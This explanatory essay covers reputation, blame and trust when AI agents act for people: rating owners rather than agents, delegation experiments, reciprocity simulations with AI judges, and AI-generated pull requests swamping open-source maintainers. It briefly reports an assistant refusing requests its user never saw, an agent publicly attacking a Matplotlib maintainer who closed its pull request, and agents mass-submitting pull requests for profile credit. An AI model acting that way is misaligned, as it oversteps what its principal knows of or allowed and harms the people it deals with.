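| The configuration | Predicting competence, including that of exact copies | It goes out of date with each change, and outsiders can't easily check it |
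| The principal | Deterring dishonesty and carelessness | The principal may be unknown or have nothing to lose |

For most purposes, a small community should rate the principal rather than the agent. Suppose four agents borrow tools for Ben in a community of thirty lenders, and each agent has let down a different three. If the lenders treat the agents as separate borrowers and don't talk to each other, each agent has a bad reputation with only 3 of the 30. Observability, q, is then 10 percent, below the one-third threshold for lending a drill. If the lenders hold the failures against Ben instead, 12 of the 30 know about him. That raises q to 40 percent, so Ben no longer benefits from cheating. He also gains nothing by retiring one agent and starting another.

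Rating the agents alone would also let Ben shift the blame onto them. Hu and colleagues warn that a score can draw attention away from the operator, whom someone could actually hold responsible. They compare agents with people who have dissociative identity disorder. Courts have never agreed on who is to blame when one personality commits an offence, but one of the approaches the paper describes holds the body responsible, whichever personality acted. In the same way, a principal could be held responsible, whichever of their agents acted.

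Ratings of configurations are still useful as warnings about competence. If Ben's agent lost the drill because its model confuses dates, Carla needs to know this if her agent uses the same model, even if she trusts Ben completely. Such a rating should lapse when the model changes, but Ben's own record should remain.

The ranchers of Shasta County judged the owners of cattle rather than the cattle themselves, because a cow can't care about its reputation. Communities should judge AI agents through their owners too. If an agent has no owner to answer for it, the community should give it no credit, however good its ratings are. Members who deal with it anyway should risk only what they can bear to lose.

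## When an AI writes, acts or judges for someone

Even if a community holds people responsible for their agents, it still has to work out what each person did. Suppose Carla messages Anna asking to borrow her drill on Saturday. Anna's AI assistant replies in her name that the drill isn't available, and Anna never sees the request. Carla then tells two neighbours that Anna turned her down.

An AI intermediary can draft a person's words, make their choices, or judge other people on their behalf, and who deserves the credit or blame depends on which of these it did. Anna's assistant wrote the reply and decided to refuse, and it may have refused because it judged Carla careless with tools.

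### Messages that Anna did not write

If Anna had read the request, decided to refuse and asked the assistant only to word the refusal politely, the refusal would still be hers, and Carla would be right to hold it against her. Carla's only mistake would be crediting Anna for the thoughtful wording.

Early research on this question studied the short replies that messaging programs suggest. PsyPost (2023) describes experiments in which people seemed more cooperative when they used these replies, but less cooperative when their partners suspected them of doing so. When the program offered only negative replies, conversations became more negative because people used those replies.

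*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), by Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar, examines whether readers take into account that AI can now write whole messages. In *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*, Molnar describes a later, larger version of the research, in which more than 1,300 Americans read AI-generated messages, such as an emailed apology. Some were told nothing about the source, while others were told that it was a human, an AI, or possibly either.

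Readers who knew that an AI had written the message thought worse of the sender. They believed the sender had made less mental effort and that the message reflected the sender less accurately. According to PsyPost, these two impressions fully explained their lower opinion of the sender. But readers who were told nothing about the source rarely suspected an AI, even if they often used one for their own messages. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found that people also think worse of senders who write their own messages with some help from an AI.

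People seem to expect AI help in general without suspecting it in the message in front of them. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes research in which Zoe Purcell and colleagues asked 765 Americans how likely they and other people were to use AI tools. On a scale from 0 to 100, the answers averaged 71 for other people and 40 for themselves. The data date from 2021 and 2022, so both numbers have probably risen.

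Anna therefore has little reason to mention her assistant. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants spent their own money to destroy an average of 36 percent of the earnings of peers who had relied entirely on a language model for a task. They also distrusted peers who said they hadn't used one, so even an honest denial didn't fully protect a peer.

This does limited harm when people are borrowing tools. A kind refusal still leaves Carla without a drill, and Anna's reputation as a lender depends mostly on whether she lends. The harm is greater when the text itself is the contribution, as with an apology, a letter of reference or code for a shared software project.

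### Choices that Anna did not make

In the actual case, Anna's assistant also made the decision. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment on how people treat someone who lets an AI decide. Of the 3,552 participants, 2,905 played five games in pairs for real money, and the other 647 tried to tell human decisions from AI ones.

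In each pair, ChatGPT could decide for one of the players. That player still received the winnings, so anyone who treated ChatGPT unfairly was taking money from a person. The five games were:

1. A trust game. The sender can pass on 2 units, which triple on the way, and the receiver decides how much to return.
2. A prisoner's dilemma. Both players get 5 if they cooperate and 3 if they cheat. A lone cheat gets 8 and leaves the cooperator with 1.
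3. A stag hunt. Both players get 8 if they cooperate, but a lone cooperator gets only 1. Cheating pays less than joint cooperation, so the difficulty is being sure of the other player.
4. A coordination game. Both players earn more if they pick the same planet from a list of five.
5. An ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split 10 units, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

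Some participants could decide separately how to act if their partner's decision came from a human or from ChatGPT. They were less cooperative towards ChatGPT in every game:

| What participants did | Human decided | ChatGPT decided |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Returned to a partner who had trusted them, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
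| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Offered in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

Dvorak and colleagues also combined all the decisions into an index, where a higher number means more money for the players. The index fell from 0.69 to 0.65 when ChatGPT took over at random, and from 0.71 to 0.63 when the partner had chosen to hand over the decision. Letting participants tailor ChatGPT to their preferences, through seven questions about their personality, made no difference to how others treated it.

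The penalty disappeared when participants could not tell who was deciding. They knew that their partner might have delegated, and most expected it, but they behaved much as they did towards humans, with an index of 0.71. Participants delegated 41 percent of decisions when they could do so secretly and 38 percent when their partner would know.

The participants' caution had little to do with how ChatGPT behaved. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and in the ultimatum game it made higher offers than people did and accepted lower ones. It behaved less well in the trust game, where it often trusted others but returned little.

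At the rates in the table, a player whose decision in the prisoner's dilemma came from ChatGPT would earn an average of 2.96, while the other player would earn 6.53. ChatGPT's frequent cooperation lowers the user's earnings, and other players don't expect it, so they cooperate less often than they would with a human. If they cooperated as often as with a human, the ChatGPT user would earn 3.24.

This is bad for reputation if it lasts, because people respond with suspicion to conduct that should earn credit. But nobody in the experiment had a reputation. Dvorak and colleagues gave participants no feedback between games, so nobody could find out that ChatGPT cooperated. On Anna's street, neighbours would soon learn whether her assistant lends the drill. The experiment also used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023, and people may have grown more used to such systems since.

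Delegating also sometimes leads people to act more selfishly or even cheat, according to evidence cited in the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). Anna might be embarrassed to refuse Carla to her face but quite comfortable letting an assistant turn down requests for her Saturdays.

### Who gets the blame for the refusal

Carla may blame Anna, the assistant, or the company that supplies it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) suggests that the assistant would get much of the blame. In one experiment, some participants read about a hack that an AI carried out on a human's instructions, and others read about one that a human carried out on an AI's instructions. When both parties had some say in what happened, participants put more blame on the one who carried out the hack, whether human or AI.

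Since the assistant loses nothing, someone else should take over its share of the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) had mock jurors divide the fault for an accident among an AI system, the company that deployed it, its user and the victim, and then divide it again without the AI. A juror might first give the AI 15 percent, the company 40, the user 35 and the victim 10. If the company takes over the AI's share, it has 55 percent. If the juror instead scales up the other three shares in proportion, the company gets 47 percent, the user 41 and the victim 12, so the victim bears part of the blame for what the AI did.

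On the tool-lending street, misplaced blame weakens the incentive to be honest. Let h be the share of informed lenders who hold a refusal against Anna instead of her assistant. Refusing others then costs her help with probability hq instead of q, so honesty pays only when

hq > c/b.

If half of the lenders know about the refusals and c/b is one third, an assistant that refuses everyone leaves Anna worse off only if more than two thirds of those who know blame her. If only half of them do, she is better off with that assistant. Dvorak and colleagues note that people may delegate precisely to avoid blame for selfish decisions.

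It still seems harsh to blame Anna for refusing a request she never saw. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that audits of delegated work must distinguish an agent that failed from one that carried out a malicious instruction. Carla can't audit the assistant, but she can phone Anna. If Anna apologises, lends the drill and changes the settings, the refusal was a mistake. If the assistant turns Carla down again next month, Anna is responsible for that refusal because she had been warned.

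Shasta County's ranchers gave the owner of a stray cow the same chance to put things right. But this works only if Carla can reach Anna without going through the assistant.

### Helping a bot earns less credit

Neighbours also have to decide whether to help an AI, and whether to think well of people who do. *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments that examined both decisions.

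Their chain experiment put two people and two simple bots into a ring of four. In each round, a player could give up to 10 tokens to a neighbour, and each token doubled in value when given. Before deciding, the player saw how much that neighbour had just given to someone else. Nobody could return a gift directly, so players could benefit from giving only through their reputation. The bots always gave the same amount they had seen their neighbour give.

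Half of the groups knew which players were bots, while the others believed that all four were people. Across 2,192 participants, those who knew gave about half a token less per round. Nearly all of this difference came from people giving to a known bot. They cared about their own reputations as much as anyone else, but thought bots deserved help less. The effect then spread around the ring, because people gave less to those who had given less.

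In the other experiment, 1,985 people each made 16 separate decisions about whether to give away a single token. People were much more likely to give when an observer could reward them for it, even if the recipient was a bot. But bots still got less than people did. Participants also decided whether to give to someone after learning how that person or bot had treated a third party:

| What the possible recipient had done | Gave if it was a person | Gave if it was a bot |
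|---|---|---|
| Helped a person | 68% | 43% |
| Helped a bot | 63% | 43% |
| Refused a person | 16% | 12% |
| Refused a bot | 22% | 11% |

Helping another person, rather than refusing, raised someone's own chance of getting a token by 52 percentage points. Since a token doubles in value, that is worth 1.04 tokens on average, just more than the one token the help cost. Helping a bot raised the chance by only 41 points, worth 0.82 tokens. At these rates, reputation gives people just enough reason to help each other, but not enough to help bots.

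The bots in these experiments could not talk, had no known owner, and appeared on screen as a picture of a robot with a letter for a name. Participants did not know what happened to tokens they gave to a bot, and some may have thought the tokens were wasted. Carla has more reason to lend to Anna's assistant if she knows she is really lending to Anna. However, Harrell and Traeger cite earlier work in which people were less generous to bots even when another participant received the bots' earnings.

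The groups that believed everyone was human also contained two bots, so the chain experiment measures the effect of knowing about bots, not of adding them. It also fixed who could give to whom, whereas people in a real community might avoid the bots and deal with each other. Attitudes may differ by country too. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares trust games in Japan and the United States, but Harrell and Traeger recruited only Americans.

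### When neighbours disagree about who deserves help

An AI can also do harm or good by telling people what to think of each other, even when it lends or borrows nothing. This advice could be useful when neighbours form their opinions separately, because one disagreement then leads to another, as in Uchida's simulations.

Suppose each resident thinks well of 90 percent of the others, and their opinions are independent. Anna helps everyone she thinks well of and refuses the rest. But Dave, another resident, thinks well of 90 percent of the people Anna refuses, so 90 percent of her refusals look like cheating to him.

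Refusing to help cheats sustains cooperation but can make honest members look like cheats, a problem theorists call the punishment dilemma. It matters most under the standing and stern judging rules, and less under image scoring, which ignores the recipient's reputation.

Gossip is the traditional remedy for these disagreements. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) models gossip as one member at a time adopting another's opinions. After an average of t such conversations per member, the share of disagreements that remains is e^(−t), or 37 percent after one conversation and 5 percent after three.

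### Agents that tell cheats apart

Two models by Alexandre Pires and Fernando Santos suggest that AI agents could support cooperation even without much gossip. *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) first covers the easier case, where news spreads perfectly and everyone agrees on each member's reputation. A hundred members play the donation game. The simulated humans always help, never help, or help only those with a good reputation, and they tend to copy whoever earns the most. The AI agents keep to one of these strategies permanently.

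When a favour gives the recipient only twice what the helper gives up, nearly all the simulated humans cheat. Replacing four of the hundred with agents that help only reputable members greatly increases cooperation under image scoring, standing and stern judging. When the recipient gains only 1.1 times what the helper gives up, it takes about fifteen such agents under standing and stern judging. Cooperation rises partly because the simulated humans copy the agents, but it still rises, by a smaller amount, when nobody can copy them.

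Agents that help everyone are no use, because cheats exploit them. A few agents that always cheat destroy whatever cooperation exists, even when favours are very valuable. The effect of AI agents therefore depends mainly on whether they can tell cheats from honest members and treat them differently.

The effect also depends on what people think of the agents. Cooperation rises further if everyone always regards them as good. If everyone always regards them as bad, a small number of agents still increases cooperation, but larger numbers reduce it because the agents also refuse to help each other. Harrell and Traeger's study was closer to this second case, since bots filled half of the positions and participants thought them less deserving.

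In *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires and Santos (2025) study the harder case, where everyone keeps a private opinion. There is now a single agent, which every member sometimes deals with, though it could equally be many copies that share one memory. People judge the agent only by what it does and each other by one of four norms, and they can't imitate the agent.

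Without the agent, cooperation is almost absent except under image scoring, where it is modest. If the agent refuses to help those it considers bad, cooperation becomes widespread under standing even when only a small share of dealings involve the agent. Under stern judging, that share must be larger, and cooperation then jumps suddenly. An agent that helps everyone doesn't have this effect, and one that always cheats usually reduces cooperation.

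The agent succeeds because it has better information than any one neighbour. It deals with everyone and can judge people by how they treat it, whereas neighbours mostly watch each other as bystanders and disagree about what they saw. By rewarding cooperators, the agent increases the benefit of being honest. It also widens the gap between the reputations of cheats and honest members, so neighbours make fewer mistakes about whom to refuse.

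But once the agent does this well, most of the simulated humans stop checking reputations and help everyone. Pires and Santos describe this as delegating discrimination to the agent. This is efficient while the agent works, but if it breaks down or its supplier changes the model, cheats will find many people who are out of the habit of refusing help. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, cooperation collapsed when too many members helped everyone.

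Neither model includes real people. In *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires (2025) acknowledges that gaps remain between theory and experiments. Pires was developing studies to test how people judge each other and AI agents.

There is some experimental evidence that bots can help people by making direct reciprocity easier, but we can learn little from it about reputation. In *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, players had 30 units to share among their neighbours and generally tried to give back what they had received. Someone who received 20 units from each of two neighbours could not repay both. Bots that gave little made it easier for people to return what they got.

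### How language models judge people

The agents in these models follow whatever norm the theorist gives them, while a real assistant's norm comes from its training. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) points out that language models cooperating through gossip draw on social reasoning they already had.

Pires and colleagues tested which norms 21 models use by giving them 43,200 short stories in which one person helped or refused to help another. Each story stated the reputation of the person who needed help, and the model had to call the person who had helped or refused good or bad. The names and the kind of help needed, such as money or food, varied between stories.

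Nearly all the models judged that helping a good person is good and refusing one is bad. Most also judged it good to help someone with a bad reputation, but the models differed on whether refusing such a person was acceptable. Older and smaller models tended towards image scoring, which counts every refusal as bad, while newer and larger ones tended towards standing, which allows justified refusals.

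Pires and colleagues then simulated communities in which everyone consults the same model and adopts its norm completely. The table gives the share of occasions on which members helped when everyone shared the same opinion of each member and the recipient of a favour gained five times what the helper gave up. It includes shunning, a norm under which members earn a good name only by helping someone reputable.

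| Norm | Members helped | Models close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 96% | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Standing | 75% | Many newer models lean this way |
| Image scoring | 51% | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Shunning | 24% | Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B combine it with image scoring |

The ranking changes completely when people form opinions separately. Llama 3.3 70B's norm then produces almost no cooperation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's still produces a moderate amount. A strict norm therefore works well when everyone hears the verdicts of a single judge, but a cruder one does less damage when each neighbour's assistant forms its own opinion.

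Small inconsistencies can also reduce cooperation. GPT-4o's norm was close to the one called standing, but it produced little cooperation because it sometimes approved of refusing to help someone with a good reputation. Nearly all the models also judged donors differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested, and the context of the request affected their judgments even more.

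Telling the models to maximise cooperation was only a partial solution, because they moved towards image scoring, which works better with private opinions but worse with public ones.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, found a similar leniency in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They studied groups of three in which each member can contribute to a shared project. In theory, the norms that best protect cooperation tell members to contribute when everyone else has a good reputation, but allow a member in good standing to refuse when the group includes one known cheat. Given only basic information, both models approved of nearly all contributions and disapproved of nearly all refusals. Even with hints about the theory, they only occasionally approved of refusing because of a single cheat.

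If neighbours who repair fences together followed such a model's advice, Ben could come to every repair, do no work and still benefit, because anyone who stopped working in protest would lose their good reputation. Wei and colleagues conclude that these models are too forgiving to be reliable judges.

### One judge for the whole street

A shared judge removes disagreement, but when it makes a mistake, everyone gets the same wrong opinion. Suppose 30 lenders each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing to lend Anna a drill. If they judge her separately, about three will refuse, and she can still borrow from the others. The chance that most of them will refuse is less than one in 200 million. If they all follow one AI with the same error rate, the average number of wrongful refusals is still three, but there is a 90 percent chance that nobody refuses her and a 10 percent chance that everybody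 does, which would leave her unable to borrow a drill.

Asking around doesn't correct such an error. Carla has good reason to believe several neighbours who independently say that Anna is unreliable, but if they are all repeating the same model's output, she has only one source. If the model is biased against names like Anna's, it will also make the same mistake again.

In the private-opinion model, Pires and Santos assume that when the agent misremembers someone's reputation, every copy of it makes the same mistake. Cooperation survives, but they gave the agent an error rate of only 1 percent, and the errors are random. Unlike these random errors, a lasting bias against some members would exclude the same people each time.

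Wrongly judging people bad also does more damage than wrongly judging them good. Wei and colleagues found that some of the norms that work best in groups have a tipping point. If too many members have a bad reputation, they rarely meet enough reputable people to repair it, and eventually nearly everyone has one. The trap disappears when wrongly judging people bad is not much more common than wrongly judging them good. A forgiving judge is therefore less dangerous than a harsh one in this respect, even though it lets more cheats through.

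People probably would not accept a shared judge in any case. *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* reports a survey of 446 people in Britain, in which 40 percent found it unacceptable for an AI to measure moral traits and 26 percent found it acceptable. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes two experiments about an employee who refuses to help a selfish colleague. When participants saw a single verdict from a manager, it made no difference whether the manager was human or AI. When they saw two opposing verdicts, they preferred the AI's only if the AI approved of the refusal and the human condemned it.

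That preference might be useful, because people hesitate to approve justified refusals. But it is far from the complete obedience the simulations assume, and it appeared in only one of the combinations tested.

For a small community, the gain from a shared judge is probably smaller than these models suggest. The baseline in the models is people who never discuss their opinions, whereas neighbours who talk to each other already settle most of their disagreements, and can do so using facts that the models leave out. Under all four norms, a judge considers only whether the donor helped and whether the recipient had a good name. If Carla's name is good, a judge following any of these norms marks Anna down for refusing her, even if Anna never saw the request.

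## When effort no longer shows who is serious

Neighbours who have known Anna for years can phone her to find out why her assistant refused a request. Newcomers don't have that history, but they can earn a first hearing by doing work that a careless person wouldn't bother to do, even if nobody can look up their past conduct. Someone who moves onto the tool-lending street might spend a Saturday repairing the shared fence, and someone who wants to join a software project might fix one of its bugs.

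AI can't mend the fence, but it can fix the bug, or at least produce something that looks like a fix.

### What a good first patch tells a group

Economists call this costly signalling. People show that they have a hidden quality by doing something that would be too hard or expensive for anyone without it. In Michael Spence's classic 1973 model, a degree can impress employers even if the courses taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find it harder to get one.

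Suppose a hearing from a project's regulars is worth ten hours of work to anyone who wants to join. A serious newcomer already uses the program, knows where it goes wrong and can fix a bug in six hours. A careless one would have to learn the code from scratch, which would take twenty. Only the serious newcomer does the work, so the fix separates the two types. In general, a signal separates them when

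cost to a serious person < value of a hearing < cost to a careless person.

AI can reduce the work without weakening the signal. If it cut the serious newcomer's time to one hour and left the careless one's at twenty, the fix would be just as informative and less of a chore. The signal fails when the careless newcomer's time also drops below ten hours, because then both types do the work.

Real signals are rarely this clear-cut, since some serious people write bad patches and some careless people write good ones. The table shows what a competent-looking patch tells the regulars in three situations:

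| Newcomers | Serious ones with a good patch | Careless ones with a good patch | Chance that a good patch has a serious author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 serious, 100 careless, without AI | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| 100 serious, 100 careless, with AI | 95 | 80 | 54% |
| 100 serious, 300 careless, with AI | 95 | 240 | 28% |

The regulars once had to read 1.1 good patches on average to find one serious newcomer. In the last row they have to read 3.5. Keeping out the extra 200 careless newcomers would only bring the chance that a good patch comes from a serious newcomer back to 54 percent, because AI has also made serious and careless newcomers' work look alike. Serious newcomers lose out too, because each good patch now earns its author less credit, even though more of them produce one.

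The work also served as dues of the kind Friedman and Resnick described, because a cheat who dropped a damaged name had to repeat the work under the next one. If an agent can do it in a few minutes, whitewashing becomes easier.

### Tailored letters on Freelancer.com

The best measurements of this effect come from job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Nearly all applicants are strangers to the employer. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how closely each proposal addressed the particular job, from 0 to 18.

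Before ChatGPT, on a site where bids ranged from $30 to $250, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Employers had good reason to favor these proposals, because workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more and were also more likely to do the job well.

By the spring of 2024, the average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, and the advantage of a higher score had shrunk to about $15. Among proposals that workers wrote with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones took less time. Tailoring also no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job successfully.

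Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market without written proposals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. The simulation is a worst case, since real proposals kept some of their value. Total gains to workers and employers fell by only about 1 percent.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data on more than 5 million applications to study the effects of the AI tool the site introduced in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so people who still wrote their own benefited less from the effort.

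Employers relied more on workers' reputations instead. The correlation between replies and the site's reputation score rose by 22 percent, and Cui and colleagues warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers. They found no change in overall hiring or wages during the few months they studied.

So easier writing made a reputation more valuable on Freelancer.com and made it harder for people without one to get started. Reputation was also a poor substitute for the lost signal. According to Galdin and Silbert, everything else employers could see about a worker, including reputation, accounted for only about 3 percent of the differences in ability.

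### Patches from strangers

Freelancer.com is an enormous market, but volunteer open-source software projects are closer to the small communities where reputation works best. They publish their code and let anyone propose changes, but many depend on a few regulars called maintainers, who know each other's work and decide which changes to accept. An outsider proposes a change by sending a pull request. A maintainer reads it, asks questions, and either merges it into the code or closes it.

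Contributing to an open source project used to take outsiders enough effort to discourage most people who weren't serious. Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, calls this effort "a natural gating mechanism". It never kept out everyone who wasn't serious. At a March 2026 panel organised by the software company Pydantic, Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python language, recalled people sending one-line spelling corrections just to call themselves Python contributors on a CV.

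*When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) describes a discussion among fifteen maintainers at EuroPython 2026, Europe's largest Python conference. The maintainers kept returning to the loss of human contact, though the organisers had expected the main complaint to be how long AI-assisted code takes to review. They had enjoyed teaching people who found bugs how to fix them, and now they often couldn't tell whether there was anyone to teach. One maintainer suspected that a contributor was an agent, then found out it was a person who had only been trying to help.

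Others described "karma farming", which means opening many pull requests on well-known projects to improve one's profile. Wasser had recently banned an account from one of her projects after it submitted dozens of pull requests within hours. She was certain it was an agent, and noted that people normally need weeks or months to build that sort of record.

We can't tell from fifteen people at a conference how common this is. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop" (low-quality AI output) or something similar. They found 1,786. The monthly count stayed at only a few until the summer of 2025 and reached 342 in May 2026.

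Maintainers merged only 11 of the pull requests they called slop. That figure means little, because maintainers are unlikely to accept work they describe that way. It matters more that the rejected pull requests looked ordinary from the outside. The typical one changed two files, the same as in a study from before AI coding tools, when projects merged about 85 percent of pull requests. Two thirds of the slop referred to a known problem in the project. Maintainers therefore had to read each pull request or go by instinct. In 117 cases the only reason they gave was that it looked like AI, and in 439 they gave no reason.

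The problem was also concentrated in a few projects. Only 76 of the 10,000 had any such pull requests, half of those had four or fewer, and two received 42 percent of the total. Raskin and colleagues consider their count a minimum, since maintainers may use other words or close a pull request without labelling it. Still, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports the same pattern from a Linux Foundation survey. A contribution to a famous project looks better on a CV, so obscure projects probably attract fewer people who only want the credit.

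Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, examined 1.2 million pull requests to 294 widely used projects, whatever maintainers thought of them. They projected the patterns of 2023 and 2024 into 2025 and compared the projection with what happened:

| | People who contributed once | People who contributed repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per week | 5.8% above projection | 6.9% above projection |
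| Share that maintainers merged | 18.2% below projection | 3.5% below projection |

Both groups sent slightly more patches than expected, but the share merged fell far more for one-time contributors. This fits the signalling account, in which a known contributor's record still counts after the patch itself has stopped being informative. However, maintainers may have merged a smaller share of strangers' patches because the patches were worse or because maintainers had become more suspicious of good ones, and the numbers don't show which. Afroz and colleagues also couldn't see who had used AI, so other changes in 2025 may have contributed to the drop.

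An increase of 6 percent is small, but the data end in December 2025, before the steepest rise that Raskin and colleagues found.

### Projects that closed the door

The data-transfer tool curl used to pay people who reported security flaws. In the early years, more than 15 percent of reports were real, but from 2025 fewer than 5 percent were, so volunteers had to check over twenty reports to find one flaw. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026, according to *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口* (Chiang, 2026), a column on how open-source projects are restricting outsiders.

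Pull requests did not cause curl the same trouble. Nobody on the project looks at one until it has passed about 200 automated checks, so a bad patch wastes the contributor's time rather than the maintainers'. Security reports have no equivalent test, so a person has to read each one to find out whether it is nonsense.

Other projects, such as tldraw and Flue, refuse all outside pull requests, and their maintainers prefer to have their own agents write the changes (MacManus, 2026, *PRs NOT Welcome*). GitHub has made it easier to keep outsiders out. Chiang recounts that by February 2026 maintainers could turn pull requests off or accept them only from members. From June, they could also limit how many each outsider has open at once and accept problem reports only from members.

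Per-person limits on pull requests help against people who send a great many. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, describes contributors who submitted more than ten in one day to Apache DataFusion, a database project he helps maintain. The project then set a limit. But most of the contributors in Raskin and colleagues' data had only one pull request marked as slop, and a per-person limit doesn't reduce the load when many people send one each.

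In October GitHub let maintainers exempt people automatically if their accounts are old enough or they have had enough pull requests merged in the project. Employers on Freelancer.com likewise turned to reputation once they could learn little from a good cover letter. Merged work is harder to fake than an account's age, which only requires waiting.

Chiang mainly objects that these restrictions address the number of contributions but not the problem of trust. Effort can show that someone is serious, but a serious person can still have bad intentions. In two major attacks on open-source software, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the harmful versions came from accounts that people already trusted.

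### Asking for disclosure and understanding

Most projects that have written rules about AI still allow it. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, collected 281 policies, mostly from popular GitHub projects. They found that 83 percent permit or encourage AI in code and 15 percent forbid it. The conditions are more interesting:

| What the policy says | Share of policies |
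|---|---|
| A person must be closely involved, for example by reviewing, testing or explaining the change | 67% |
| Contributors must disclose their use of AI | 49% |
| The human contributor is responsible for the result | 43% |
| People may not use AI to write comments or discuss the change | 28% |

Making the human responsible follows the same principle as judging Ben for what his agents do with borrowed tools. In RedMonk's *Somebody is always paying the token bill* (2026), Jason Brooks of the software company Red Hat argues that a project can always insist on a responsible human, because every agent has someone who started it and someone who pays for it.

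Disclosure is a weaker requirement because it relies on the honesty of the people it is supposed to catch. Contributors had disclosed their use of AI in only 14 percent of the pull requests that maintainers marked as slop, and admitted it when asked in another 2 percent. People who disclose take a risk, since readers think less of someone who admits using AI. The JavaScript project Deno tries to change this incentive by promising not to penalize AI use while rejecting pull requests when it suspects that contributors hid it.

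Asking contributors to show that they understand their work comes closer to restoring the lost signal. Someone who has studied the problem can explain a fix in a few minutes, but someone who only passed on an agent's output has to study it first. At the Pydantic panel, van Rossum said that maintainers of Python's main project ask a question about the pull request and close it if they get no answer within two weeks.

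According to the organisers' account of the panel, this mostly works because engagement is hard to fake. Faking it may soon become easier. Lamb often gets what look like unedited AI replies to his review comments within minutes. Jeremiah Lowin, who created the software project FastMCP, told the panel that he had tried requiring contributors to report a problem before sending a fix. They filed the report one second before the fix. Rejecting pull requests with very long descriptions worked better, but he expected models to learn to write shorter ones within about three months.

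A written test of understanding therefore has the same weakness as the patch. It works only while answering takes a careless person more effort than a serious one, and each improvement in the models reduces that difference. A conversation in person or a long record of using the software would be harder to fake, but both take more of a maintainer's time.

Afroz and colleagues asked 229 people who work on open-source software which remedies their projects were likely to adopt:

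| Remedy | Likely to adopt it |
|---|---|
| Stricter automated tests | 73% |
| Closing suspicious submissions without review | 71% |
| Checking that contributors understand their work | 67% |
| Requiring disclosure of AI use | 63% |
| Having AI do a first review | 48% |
| Verifying identity or asking members to vouch for newcomers | 39% |
| Recruiting more people to sort submissions | 34% |

Support was highest for remedies that put little burden on regular members. Afroz and colleagues think these may do the most harm to newcomers whose first attempts are clumsy but sincere. The damage would take years to show, because a project can run for a long time with its existing members. Closing a pull request can also cause trouble for a maintainer. An agent publicly attacked a maintainer of the Python library Matplotlib for doing so.

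### Whether only the code should count

Some maintainers see no reason to care who wrote a contribution. Lowin told the panel that he will merge a short, clearly explained change whether a person or a model produced it, and that he objects only to the burden of reviewing bad ones. There are good arguments for his position. If tests show that a change works, rejecting it because its author made no effort hurts the software's users for no benefit. Judging only the change also gives a talented stranger without connections the same chance as anyone else.

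AI-written changes are often good enough to accept. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that projects accepted 83 percent of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 66 percent from Anthropic's Claude and 45 percent from GitHub's Copilot. Some people run agents on projects they already belong to, so these rates don't measure how well agents do for people new to a project.

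Agents can also do some of maintainers' work for them. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) describes a plugin for the website software WordPress that he started in 2011 and had almost abandoned. He made seven changes to it in 2023 and four in 2024. In 2026 the plugin had its busiest year, with 756 changes by early November, 478 of them made by his agents. Balter reads everything they write. A maintainer writing on the Scientific Python blog worries about losing the pleasure of working with other people, but hopes that AI will take over the chores that keep maintainers from more interesting work.

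But Balter chose the tasks and is responsible for the results, so his agents didn't need to convince anyone that they were serious. A stranger who opens a pull request is asking someone else to check the work. The pull request may also be the start of a long association, so a reviewer who judges only the code misses much of what the project can gain from a review.

The Zig programming language project bans all AI contributions. In *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026), Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation argues that most of what a contributor brings to a project comes later, after they have become skilled and trusted. Reviewing their first contribution is therefore a bet on that future. Cro compares it to poker, where "you play the person, not the cards".

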